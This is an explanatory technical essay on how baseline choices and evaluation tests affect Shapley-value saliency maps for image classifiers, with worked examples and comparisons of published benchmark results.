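An image classifier needs a colour value for every pixel, so a program has to hide a region by replacing its pixels, and the replacements also affect the classifier's output. In game theory, where Shapley values originated, a player can simply stay out of a coalition. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, call defining absence a core challenge in explaining neural networks. Vision transformers can instead skip hidden patches, but for many of them, an image with missing patches may be as unlike the training images as one with a grey square.

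### The baseline in a linear classifier

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see when the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*. A visible pixel *p* contributes *w*<sub>*p*</sub>*x*<sub>*p*</sub> to this score. A hidden one contributes *w*<sub>*p*</sub>*b*<sub>*p*</sub>, where *b*<sub>*p*</sub> is the baseline's value at that pixel. Revealing region *i* therefore changes the score by

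$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\sum_{p\in i}w_p\,(x_p-b_p)$$

Pixels outside the region contribute the same amount before and after, so they cancel out. The change is the same for every coalition *S*, so the Shapley value, which averages the change over coalitions, is also this sum. If the region has the same colour as the baseline, every term is zero, however large the weights are.

Suppose a greyscale photograph shows a dog with a black nose and a white chest in front of a grey wall. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Each of the three regions has 100 pixels, with weights of −0.04 per pixel for the nose, 0.02 for the chest and 0.01 for the wall. The negative weight means that a darker nose raises the score for "dog". The Shapley values depend on the baseline as follows:

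| Baseline | Black nose | White chest | Grey wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mid-grey | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |

Painting the nose white would lower the score by 4, more than any brightness change in the other two regions could. Yet with a black baseline the nose gets no credit, and an auditor reading that map would conclude that the classifier does not use it. The wall's credit is positive, zero or negative depending on the baseline. Even a uniform change in the photograph's lightness would alter the map, because it moves every pixel closer to or further from the baseline.

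The zero for the nose is correct if the question is only how much the nose's difference from black adds to the score. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this kind of answer in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* for baselines that average over a dataset. They argue that an input with exactly its average value does not help explain why the output differs from the average. That makes sense for a person's income, but a dog without a nose would not have a black patch in its place.

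Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For example, a bank explaining a refused loan can compare the applicant with someone of the same age who differs only in things the applicant could change, such as having a high school diploma. They admit that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another, which seems to be the case for most photographs.

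### Black, mean colour, noise, blur and generated pixels

Black is a common replacement for hidden regions. *BSED* (2023), a Shapley-based method for explaining object detectors, assumes that a black image contains no information. But black pixels can add information by resembling part of an object. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes a small photograph of a skunk in which blacking out either of two pixels changes the predicted label to "mouse", probably because a single black dot on the fur looks like an eye.

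The mean colour of the dataset is less conspicuous. However, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, a pixel already close to the mean barely changes, so its information may survive, as with the grey wall in the example. Many classifiers also use normalised pixel values, in which zero is the mean colour rather than black, so a "zero baseline" can refer to either colour.

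Random noise avoids a single fixed colour but adds fine detail that was not in the photograph. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour. A blurred lawn is still green, so if the classifier relies on the lawn's colour rather than the blades of grass, blurring hardly changes the score and the lawn gets too little credit.

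Generative models can fill the hidden region with content that suits its surroundings. The result looks more natural but depends on the generator. If the generator replaces the dog's head with that of a similar dog, the score may hardly fall, even if the classifier relies mainly on heads. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for data that vary over space and time, compares two generative models of different strength with zeros, means and values copied from other sequences. It describes the generated values as closer to real data but imperfect, because they depend on what the generator has learned or on assumptions about the data.

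*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) avoids missing regions by using attributes of a face as players. An image generator changes attributes such as age or baldness, and attributes outside the coalition stay as they were. In one example, a classifier's attractiveness score falls from 0.73 to 0.12 when five attributes change. Increased baldness accounts for 0.34 of the drop and greater age for 0.28. Every image shows a complete face, but the result is a list of attributes rather than a map. Lahiri and colleagues also want to prevent the generator from changing related attributes along with the intended one.

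### Six baselines in MorphoSHAP

Prabhakaran and colleagues normally use a mid-grey baseline in MorphoSHAP, but they also tried five others on ImageNet photographs and on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images of land use. They measured the results with insertion and deletion tests. The insertion score is the average class probability as the program restores shapes, starting with the most important. The deletion score is the average as it removes them in the same order.

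| Baseline | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

Filling hidden regions with black does worst on both tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute its low insertion score mainly to the satellite images, where they think black areas look very different from anything in the training data. They may be right, but readers cannot check this because they report only averages over the two datasets.

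They also call MorphoSHAP highly robust to the choice of baseline. The insertion scores partly support this if black is excluded. The deletion scores support it less, since the score with black is almost twice the score with white. The baselines also rank differently on the two measures. The mean colour ranks first for insertion and fifth for deletion, while white ranks fourth for insertion and first for deletion.

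The table cannot show which baseline gives the most faithful map, because MorphoSHAP tests each map with the baseline used to calculate it, so both the map and the test change from row to row. Similar scores also do not mean that the maps are similar. A more direct way to check how much the map depends on the baseline would be to calculate several maps of the same photograph with different baselines and compare how they rank the regions.

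### The case against realistic baselines

None of these constant colours produces anything like an ordinary photograph. A program can avoid large uniform patches by copying the hidden pixels from a randomly chosen image and averaging the class score over many such images. But the parts still do not match, and the result might be a dog's head on a kitchen table. A conditional baseline uses only content that could plausibly appear together with the visible part. The two value functions are

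$$v_{\text{random}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where *x*<sub>*S*</sub> stands for the visible pixels and *x*′ for the image that supplies the hidden ones.

Conditional baselines can give credit to a region that the classifier ignores. Recall the imaginary dataset in which every image consists of two identical halves. Suppose that half of the images show dogs, and that a classifier outputs 1 if the left half shows a dog and 0 otherwise. It never uses the right half. For an image of a dog, the average outputs are:

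| Visible halves | None | Left | Right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the random baseline, revealing the left half always adds 0.5 and revealing the right half adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. With the conditional baseline, if a dog is visible on the right, the program must also put a dog on the left. Whichever half is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each half gets 0.25, and a classifier that used only the right half would get the same map.

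Janzing and colleagues give this example with two binary features that are always equal. The null-player property does not prevent the right half from receiving credit, because adding the right half changes the value of a coalition even though it never changes the classifier's output.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model ignores seven of its ten inputs, but conditional baselines gave non-zero scores to those seven. The paper also analyzes a conditional baseline that uses only real examples that match the visible features exactly. With photographs, the only match would usually be the photograph itself, so whichever region appeared first would get all the credit, and averaging over all orders would give every region the same score. Conditional baselines for images therefore need a model that estimates what could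 fill the hidden regions, and different models will give different maps.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single fixed baseline. They prove that the resulting Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a set of axioms about the classifier itself, including zero credit for any input it does not use. But they assume the baseline has already been chosen, so their proof does not help with choosing between a black baseline and a grey one.

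Janzing and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing observation from intervention. Someone who sees a dog in the right half can infer that there is also one in the left, but pasting a dog into the right half does not change the left. Because the pixels cause the classifier's output, one should measure their effect by intervening, which means drawing the hidden pixels from real images without regard to the visible ones.

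Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's value function with conditional baselines, but their software approximates it by treating features as independent, which amounts to using random baselines. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is correct and the definition is wrong, so they think bringing the approximation closer to the definition makes SHAP worse. In their experiments with linear models, random baselines gave much smaller errors than conditional ones. But they measured these errors against the linear formula above, with the average input as the baseline, and someone who favours conditional baselines would not accept that formula as the truth.

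### The case for realistic baselines

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues object that random baselines test a classifier on inputs unlike its training data. The classifier's output for a patchwork of unrelated images may be arbitrary, and the Shapley value averages over many such outputs.

An experiment with artificial data demonstrates the problem. Each data point has 20 numbers. In 99% of the points, all 20 are noisy copies of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five numbers are copies of the opposite value. A program learned to find the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to its first five numbers. With random baselines, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when there was very little noise, and two thirds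 failed at the highest noise level. Conditional baselines failed far less often. The random baselines caused errors because they mixed parts of unrelated data points, which created new outliers.

Frye and colleagues also argue that random baselines can hide a model's dependence on a feature. They trained a network to predict people's incomes from census data, then trained it further so that changing the entry for sex had little effect on its output. The new network made the same prediction as the old one in over 98.5% of cases, but with random baselines the overall Shapley value for sex fell to zero. With conditional baselines, it stayed similar to the original network's. A network can keep its predictions while barely using the entry for sex by inferring sex from other entries. Similarly, an image classifier might infer the lawn from green light reflected on the dog's belly.

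Their evidence is weaker for images. They explained a network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each pixel as a player. The strokes of the digits stood out clearly with conditional baselines, while the maps with random baselines were more diffuse. They also found that the random-baseline maps depended mainly on coalitions with most pixels visible, because only then could the network make informed predictions, which supports their claim about unrealistic inputs. But clear strokes show only that a map is plausible, and the network might use something less tidy.

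The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Frye and colleagues want two models to have the same explanation if they give the same outputs for all realistic inputs. They show that for a perfectly accurate model, conditional Shapley values describe how well each feature predicts the label, so these values describe the data as much as the model. But the classifier that uses the left half and the one that uses the right half also agree on every image in their dataset. They would disagree on a photo of two different animals, and an auditor would want to know this in advance.

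Random or constant baselines have an important advantage for finding the regions a classifier uses, because a region the classifier ignores never gets credit. But a region it does use may still score zero if it matches the baseline, and a high score may partly reflect the classifier's reaction to an unnatural replacement patch.

What replaces a hidden region also matters for the trained copies that Covert and colleagues use to explain vision transformers. Frye and colleagues train a similar network to reproduce a model's output from partial inputs, and show that the ideal result is the model's average output given the visible part of the input. If a copy learns to infer the hidden content from the visible patches, its saliency map may therefore assign importance to patches that the original classifier does not use.

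### A compromise that weights images by realism

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep a fixed baseline but give unrealistic images less weight. Their value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,b_{\bar S})$$

where *f* is the classifier's score for the partly hidden image and *p* is the probability density of such an image in the real data. They estimate *p* by training a second network to distinguish real images from partly hidden ones. They also prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, one of which limits how much the value can change when someone alters the classifier's behaviour only on very unusual inputs.

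To test this, they repeated the census experiment with a network altered to hide its dependence on sex. The Shapley value for sex became negative with a fixed baseline, fell by more than half with the conditional methods, and fell only slightly with the new value function.

But this method can also credit a region that the classifier ignores. Suppose hidden regions are replaced with black, and the classifier that uses only the left half outputs 1 when that half is visible and 0 when it is black. If the complete image has a weight of 1 and an image with one black half has a weight of 0.1, the left half alone is worth 0.1, the right half alone 0, and both together 1. The Shapley values are then 0.55 for the left half and 0.45 for the right half, which gets credit only because it makes the image look real.

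The ImageNet results fit this explanation. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. For the classifier's score multiplied by the density, their method reached 0.207, compared with 0.270 for the fixed baseline and 0.348 for a conditional one. For the classifier's score alone, the fixed baseline did best at 0.504, followed by their method at 0.549 and the conditional one at 0.556. They suggest that their maps highlight pixels that affect both the score and the density. They used only ten random orders per image, so individual pixel scores must be quite noisy. Still, on these numbers, their method is not the best choice for someone who cares only about the classifier.

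### Measuring absence through interactions

Ren and colleagues judge a baseline by its effect on the interactions between regions rather than by how realistic it looks, because a network may respond weakly to a baseline that looks strange to people and strongly to one that looks harmless. If a network recognises a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak together, hiding the forehead should remove that interaction completely without creating a new one, for example by introducing a black line that the network detects as an edge.

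One paper gives a small example of how a wrong baseline distorts Shapley values. Suppose the score is (*a* − 2)(*b* − 3), and two pixels have values *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, so the score is 1. With a baseline of 2 for *a* and 3 for *b*, hiding either pixel brings the score to zero, and each pixel gets a Shapley value of 0.5. With a baseline of 1 for both, the fully hidden image scores 2, and the Shapley values become −1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so *a* appears to count against the class and *b* appears irrelevant.

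To compare baselines, Ren and colleagues divided images into an 8 by 8 grid and hid random squares. They then added up the strength of all interactions, subtracted the amount found in white noise, and divided the result by the total for the original image. Lower ratios are better. They used 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10:

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
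| Black | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean value works better than black, blur and the conditional baseline on the digits but is the worst on the photographs. Partly hidden digits have even stronger interactions than the originals when black replaces the hidden regions. The samples are small, but they give no reason to expect one standard baseline to work best for every kind of image.

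The low ratios for the learned baselines are less surprising than they look, because Ren and colleagues choose these baselines by reducing interactions among small groups of inputs, and weaker interactions lower the ratio. They justify this choice with Occam's razor, assuming that the simplest account of a network is probably the true one. That assumption would fit poorly for a network that responds to many small cues.

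They also tested the baselines on a decision tree for MNIST whose structure determines the correct Shapley value of each input. The learned baselines gave correct values for 96.8% of the inputs, compared with 93.0% for black, 92.9% for the mean and 93.4% for the baselines in SHAP. This improvement is much smaller than the interaction ratios suggest, and it requires a lot of computation.

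## How can one test whether a map shows what the classifier uses?

Ren and colleagues could check their baselines on a decision tree because its structure determines the correct answer. For most image classifiers, the correct answer isn't known in advance, so researchers have to find out what a classifier uses by changing the image. A classifier uses a region if changing only that region's content changes the class score.

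A test can change one region while other parts of the photograph are hidden. In the dog example, this affects the result because the classifier uses the grass only as a back-up, when the head or the body is hidden. The result also depends on what replaces the region. Tests that differ in which changes they make or what else they leave visible can therefore give conflicting results for the same map.

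### Insertion and deletion tests

Insertion tests start with the image fully hidden and reveal its regions in order of their scores on the map, highest first. Deletion tests start with the complete image and hide the regions in the same order. The area under the curve is the average class score over all steps. If the map ranks the regions well, this average should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

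These are the results for four possible rankings of the head (H), body (T) and grass (G):

| Ranking | Scores during insertion | Average | Scores during deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, T, G | 0, 4, 7, 7 | 4.50 | 7, 4, 2, 0 | 3.25 |
| H, G, T | 0, 4, 5, 7 | 4.00 | 7, 4, 2, 0 | 3.25 |
| T, H, G | 0, 2, 7, 7 | 4.00 | 7, 5, 2, 0 | 3.50 |
| G, T, H | 0, 2, 4, 7 | 3.25 | 7, 7, 4, 0 | 4.50 |

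The Shapley values rank the head first and the grass last, and this ranking gets the best result on both tests. But swapping the body and the grass in the ranking doesn't change the deletion test's result, because each scores 2 on its own.

Both tests depend only on how a map ranks the regions, so a map that gives the head 100, the body 1 and the grass 0.9 would score the same as the correct Shapley values.

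The averages also depend on the classifier. With the same correct map, the additive classifier from the first section would get an insertion average of 4.13 instead of 4.50, even though its Shapley values are the same. The tests can be used to compare several maps of one image and one classifier, but an average on its own does not show how good a map is. Rashid and colleagues rescale the class scores to run from 0 to 1 so that every image has the same weight in their comparison.

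A more serious problem is that the partly hidden images look unlike the training data, the same objection Frye and colleagues raised to random baselines. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) warn in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that this can make comparisons of explanation methods misleading.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines this problem for a deletion test on individual pixels. It compares several methods, mostly gradient-based, with a random ranking, and fills the deleted pixels with zeros or noise. It concludes that the class score falls both because the deleted pixels contained information and because isolated altered pixels damage the image. A map with scattered high scores can therefore do well on a deletion test simply because it spreads the damage over the whole image.

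### Judging a masking method by masking

Region-based Shapley methods, like insertion and deletion tests, hide parts of an image and record the class score. If both fill the hidden parts with the same baseline, they share its errors. Suppose a classifier reacts strongly to a grey patch in the middle of a face. The region there gets a high Shapley value, and the deletion test then confirms that value by putting the same grey patch in the same place.

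The photograph of the dog with a black nose and a white chest in front of a grey wall shows how much this can matter. With a black baseline, its Shapley values rank the chest first, then the wall, then the nose. With a white baseline, the order is nose, chest, wall. A deletion test gives these results, where lower averages are better:

| Filling used in the test | Map made with black | Map made with white |
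|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0 (average 0.75) | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 (average 1.38) |
| White | 2.5, 2.5, 3, −1 (average 1.75) | 2.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1 (average −0.38) |

Each map wins when the test uses its own baseline. A researcher could make either one look better by choosing the filling.

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), a paper on how researchers can misuse such evaluations, cites several works on fillings and the errors they cause. One of them, by Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), aims to separate pixel removal from the choice of filling, so that benchmarks rank methods consistently. A simple precaution is to repeat the test with several fillings, including some not used to make the map.

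The test becomes more circular if a method optimises the test score directly. Arras and colleagues suggest comparing every map with a random ranking and with the best ranking an exhaustive search can find. They consider that best ranking a valid explanation in its own right. A greedy version of the search takes less computation. At each step it tries all the remaining regions and keeps the one that raises the class score most, which takes 2,080 runs of the classifier for 64 superpixels.

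*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports that such searches achieve the best insertion and deletion results, and calls Shapley-style methods only moderately faithful. If faithfulness means a good result on these tests, that follows almost by definition. A Shapley value averages over all coalitions, whereas each test uses only the coalitions along a single path. Even an exact Shapley map can therefore score worse than a map found by search.

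### How the region-based methods compare

Prabhakaran and colleagues provide the widest comparison of region-based Shapley methods. They ran insertion and deletion tests on five datasets: ImageNet photographs, galaxies (Galaxy10), satellite images (EuroSAT), birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds) and microscope images of tissue (TissueMNIST). The results are averages over three classifiers: two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each cell gives the insertion score, where higher is better, followed by the deletion score, where lower is better:

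| Method | ImageNet | Galaxy10 | EuroSAT | Waterbirds | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with SLIC superpixels | 0.736 / 0.223 | 0.776 / 0.138 | 0.616 / 0.364 | 0.890 / 0.337 | 0.445 / 0.157 |
| Owen values, axis-aligned | 0.847 / 0.280 | 0.843 / 0.083 | 0.683 / 0.384 | 0.889 / 0.280 | 0.552 / 0.143 |
| ShapBPT | 0.792 / 0.175 | 0.811 / 0.074 | 0.633 / 0.330 | 0.907 / 0.292 | 0.452 / 0.139 |
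| MorphoSHAP | 0.876 / 0.126 | 0.876 / 0.116 | 0.885 / 0.116 | 0.889 / 0.257 | 0.820 / 0.144 |

MorphoSHAP has the best insertion score on four datasets and the best deletion score on three, but the comparison favours it. Each method is tested with its own units, so MorphoSHAP's test inserts and deletes whole shapes, and absent shapes are filled with the same grey used to calculate the map. The curve is also plotted against the number of units rather than the area they cover. Suppose the class probability jumps from 0 to 1 once a dog's head is visible, and two methods each have 50 units. If the top-ranked unit covers the whole dog, the probability reaches 1 after one step and the insertion score, which is the average probability, is 0.98. If the five top-ranked units are pieces of the head, it takes five steps and the score is 0.90, even though the second map is more precise.

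Neither ShapBPT nor the axis-aligned hierarchy clearly beats the other. On every dataset except Waterbirds, the axis-aligned hierarchy has the better insertion score and ShapBPT has the better deletion score.

The ImageNet result also depends on how one averages. The insertion scores in the table differ from the plain means of the scores that Prabhakaran and colleagues list for the three classifiers. Those means are 0.794 for the axis-aligned method and 0.800 for ShapBPT, which reverses the order in the table. The axis-aligned method scores higher on ResNet-50 (0.869 to 0.802), but ShapBPT scores higher on the vision transformer (0.866 to 0.771).

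Rashid and colleagues, who developed ShapBPT, found the same pattern. In their experiment with 574 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the axis-aligned method did slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion. With two vision transformers, ShapBPT did better on both. They rank ShapBPT above the axis-aligned method across seven experiments, which also include object detection, facial features and defects in hazelnuts. The advantage seems real for transformers, but neither paper supports a general rule that following an image's colours makes the map more faithful.

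Integrated Gradients, a pixel-level method that averages gradients between a baseline and the photograph, can do well on one test and badly on the other. On ImageNet, its deletion score of 0.144 is better than ShapBPT's, but its insertion score of 0.435 is the worst of the methods Prabhakaran and colleagues tested. For ResNet-50 on the satellite images, both of its scores are 0.138. This is what one would expect if the network fails as soon as scattered pixels are missing, whichever pixels they are.

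### Overlap with the object

Researchers sometimes present a map's overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object as evidence that the map is accurate. They usually measure this overlap by intersection over union, which is the area that the highlighted region and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover.

O-Shap reports a mean intersection over union of 0.338 on ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.278 for SHAP. On a measure that uses rectangular boxes around the objects, SHAP does better, with 0.615 against O-Shap's 0.471. O-Shap also lists a perturbation test among its metrics, but its results table gives no value for that test. The reported results show that O-Shap's maps follow object outlines more closely than SHAP's, but not whether they more accurately reflect what the classifier uses.

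Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on part of an object or on something that accompanies it. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because all methods are tested under the same conditions. That seems too generous, because if a classifier recognises dogs only by the lawn they stand on, a perfectly faithful map won't overlap with the dog at all, and a method that tends to highlight whole objects will score higher.

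Another ShapBPT experiment replaced the classifier with a formula whose output is the visible share of the object's pixels. The correct map is therefore known, with the same positive value for every object pixel and zero for the background. ShapBPT came closer to this map than the axis-aligned method at every number of runs compared, and the axis-aligned method needed many more runs to get as close. This is good evidence that ShapBPT finds outlines efficiently when all parts of an object count equally. The test doesn't cover less even cases, and real classifiers may depend on an eye, or on half of the object and some of its shadow.

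### Planted evidence

From about 2019, researchers built benchmarks in which they controlled the evidence. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained pairs of models knowing in advance that a feature mattered more to one than to the other. A good method should give that feature more credit in the model where it mattered more. Some widely used methods tended to give too much credit to features that mattered little.

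In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) make a classifier depend on something they add to the image, such as a watermark. They also reassign the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them well. Otherwise, the classifier could recognise the object and ignore the mark, even if the mark always matched the label. If cat and dog photographs are labelled at random and then marked according to their labels, a classifier that ignores the mark would be right only about half the time, so one with 95% accuracy on new images must be using it. A faithful map should then highlight the pixels that the mark changes.

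Casper and colleagues (2023) used trojans, hidden triggers that a developer plants during training. A trojaned network works normally until a small pattern appears in the image, then outputs a label the developer chose. For 16 methods, they measured the average absolute difference per pixel between the map and a mask that marked the trigger as 1 and everything else as 0. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but all except occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros.

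A blank map can have a lower error than a map that clearly shows the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 1,600 of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph. A blank map has an average error of 0.032. A map that assigns exactly 1 to the trigger and 0.05 to every other pixel has an average error of 0.048, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger immediately. The test also suits occlusion, because when the trigger alone determines the label, no other region can preserve that label once the trigger is covered.

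In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) used simple shapes instead of photographed objects. Their 64-by-64-pixel images contain T-shaped or L-shaped arrangements of four blocks. In the easiest task, one class has a T near one corner and the other has an L near the opposite corner. In another, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In a third, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they have the same effect on the background (both brighten it or both darken it). The backgrounds are random noise, smoothed noise or photographs.

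Clark and colleagues trained three types of classifier and tested 16 methods, including Gradient SHAP, a pixel-level method related to region-based Shapley maps. No method did best across all tasks. With smoothed noise in the background, an edge filter that never used the classifier beat nearly all the methods when the shapes moved around and when the class depended on both signs. The researchers warn that the moving shapes stood out unusually strongly, which helps an edge filter. Even so, the result shows that a map can highlight the right shape just because the shape stands out visually.

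But their definition of a correct map differs from the interventional one. They count a pixel as important only if it has a statistical link to the label. A classifier may also use pixels without such a link, which statisticians call suppressor variables, to remove noise from other pixels. For example, it may judge the general lighting from the background.

Suppose an object pixel has the value 1.5, made up of a signal of 1 and lighting of 0.5, and a background pixel has only the lighting, 0.5. A classifier can recover the signal by subtracting the background pixel from the object pixel. With a baseline of zero, the pixels' Shapley values are then 1.5 for the object and −0.5 for the background. These values are faithful, because changing the background pixel changes the output. But one of the measures in *XAI-TRIS* divides the absolute credit on the planted shape, here the object pixel, by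 the total absolute credit, so this map scores only 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Smoothing the noise creates suppressors, and most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on unsmoothed noise. Some of that drop may come from maps that correctly highlight suppressors the classifier uses, which the benchmark counts as errors. The benchmark therefore tests whether a map shows what is related to the label, which matters to a doctor looking for signs of a disease, but not whether it shows what the classifier uses.

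*AttributionLab* (2023) also relies on fully synthetic tests, and acknowledges that they may seem primitive compared with real images and networks. It presents them as a laboratory check before deployment. Failing such a check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is weaker evidence that the method works on photographs, where the information a classifier uses can be spread over many regions.

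### Mosaics of real photographs

Later work returned to ordinary classifiers. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) placed four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. They assumed that most of the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class, so they counted positive credit in the target-class photographs and negative credit in the others as correct.

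Suppose a map assigns 6 units of positive credit and 1 unit of negative credit to the target photographs, and 2 units of positive credit and 3 units of negative credit to the others. Its precision is the share of positive credit that falls on the target photographs, which is 6/8, or 0.75. Its specificity is the share of credit on the other photographs that is negative, which is 3/5, or 0.60. Random credit would give about 0.5 on both.

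Fresz and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP and seven other methods on 10,000 ImageNet mosaics. For such mosaics, they recommend Kernel SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network's layers to the pixels. Kernel SHAP was the more consistent of the two on ResNet-50, but both have clear weaknesses, and no method had an average specificity above 0.6 on that network. These results modestly support Kernel SHAP, but only for crediting the right photograph in a mosaic, a much coarser task than crediting the right region.

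They also checked whether the methods rank in the same order on different mosaics, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. For precision on ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet in general. On VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. A ranking of methods from one network may therefore not apply to another.

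Fresz and colleagues point out that a map can get a perfect score on the mosaic test by highlighting a single pixel in the correct photograph, even though such a map explains nothing. And if all photographs of a class share a background, credit for the background counts as correct, so the test can't show whether the classifier recognises the object.

### Comparing the maps of an original and an altered image

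Many questions about saliency maps involve two versions of an image, such as the original and a recoloured copy. Comparing their maps is informative only if everything else in the calculation stays the same.

The maps of the original and altered images must use matching regions. Recolouring a dog can change the superpixels, partition trees and nested shapes, and therefore the players in the Shapley game. The simplest solution is to draw the regions on the original and use them for both images, moving them with the object if the alteration moves it. Both maps should also explain the same class, even if the predicted label changes, and use the same baseline. The image's mean colour is a poor baseline for this comparison because it changes with the image.

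Spearman's rank correlation then measures how far the order of the regions has changed. If *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the difference between region *i*'s ranks on the two maps and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It ignores the size of the values, so it is useful to calculate the share of credit that moves as well:

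$$M=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> are region *i*'s shares of the total credit on the two maps. If some values are negative, each region needs two entries, one for positive and one for negative credit, each measured as a share of the total absolute credit. Otherwise a region that changes from 2 to −2 might seem unchanged.

Suppose someone recolours the dog, and the Shapley values change from 3.67 to 3.5 for the head, from 2.17 to 1 for the body, and from 1.17 to 2 for the grass. The body and the grass swap ranks, so the rank correlation is 0.5, and 16% of the credit moves between regions. The total also falls from 7 to 6.5. This drop isn't visible in the shares, so the total should be reported separately.

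Some of the change may be sampling noise. If each value has a standard error of 0.09, as the grass's value does with 100 random orders, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.13. Using the same random orders for both images reduces this error, to 0.06 if the marginal contributions in the two images have a correlation of 0.8.

One can measure the effect of noise on the whole map by computing the original image's map ten times with new random orders and comparing the results with each other. If these repeats have an average rank correlation of 0.85, a correlation of 0.8 between separately sampled maps of the original and altered images is weak evidence of a real change. Methods without random sampling, such as Owen values with a fixed budget, need a different check, such as recomputing the map with other budgets or hierarchies.

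The last step is to intervene on the regions themselves. In the example, the grass gains credit although only the dog has changed. To test whether the classifier now relies more on the grass, one can replace it in both images with the same few alternatives, such as sand, gravel and another lawn, and compare how much the class score changes. Repeating this with the dog's head or body hidden also tests whether the classifier uses the grass as a back-up. If the alteration affects several regions, copying them one at a time from the altered image into the original shows which ones change the score.

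Without this step, a low rank correlation could be mistaken for a sign of an unreliable method when the classifier now uses different regions. For example, if the new colours make the head hard to recognise, the classifier may depend more on the body and the grass, and a faithful map has to reflect that change.

An unchanged map can also be wrong. An edge filter produces nearly the same map whenever the outlines stay the same, whatever the classifier does. Even exact Shapley values can stay the same when the classifier's response changes. If the classifier responded to the recoloured dog in the same way as the additive classifier from the first section, hiding only the grass would now lower the score. The map would still be identical, with a rank correlation of 1 and no credit moved.

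## Can averaging over partial images misstate a region's role in the whole image?

A region may raise the class score when most of the image is hidden but lower it when the rest of the image is visible. The Shapley value averages over both cases, so it can be positive for a region that lowers the score in the whole image.

Changing one number in the example of the dog on the lawn produces such a case. Suppose the complete photograph scores 6.4 instead of 7:

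| Visible regions | none | H | T | G | H, T | H, G | T, G | H, T, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6.4 |

Adding the grass to the head and the body now lowers the score by 0.6. But the grass comes last in only two of the six orders, so its Shapley value falls by 0.2, from 1.17 to 0.97, and it still appears on the map as evidence for "dog". The values for the head and the body also fall by 0.2 each.

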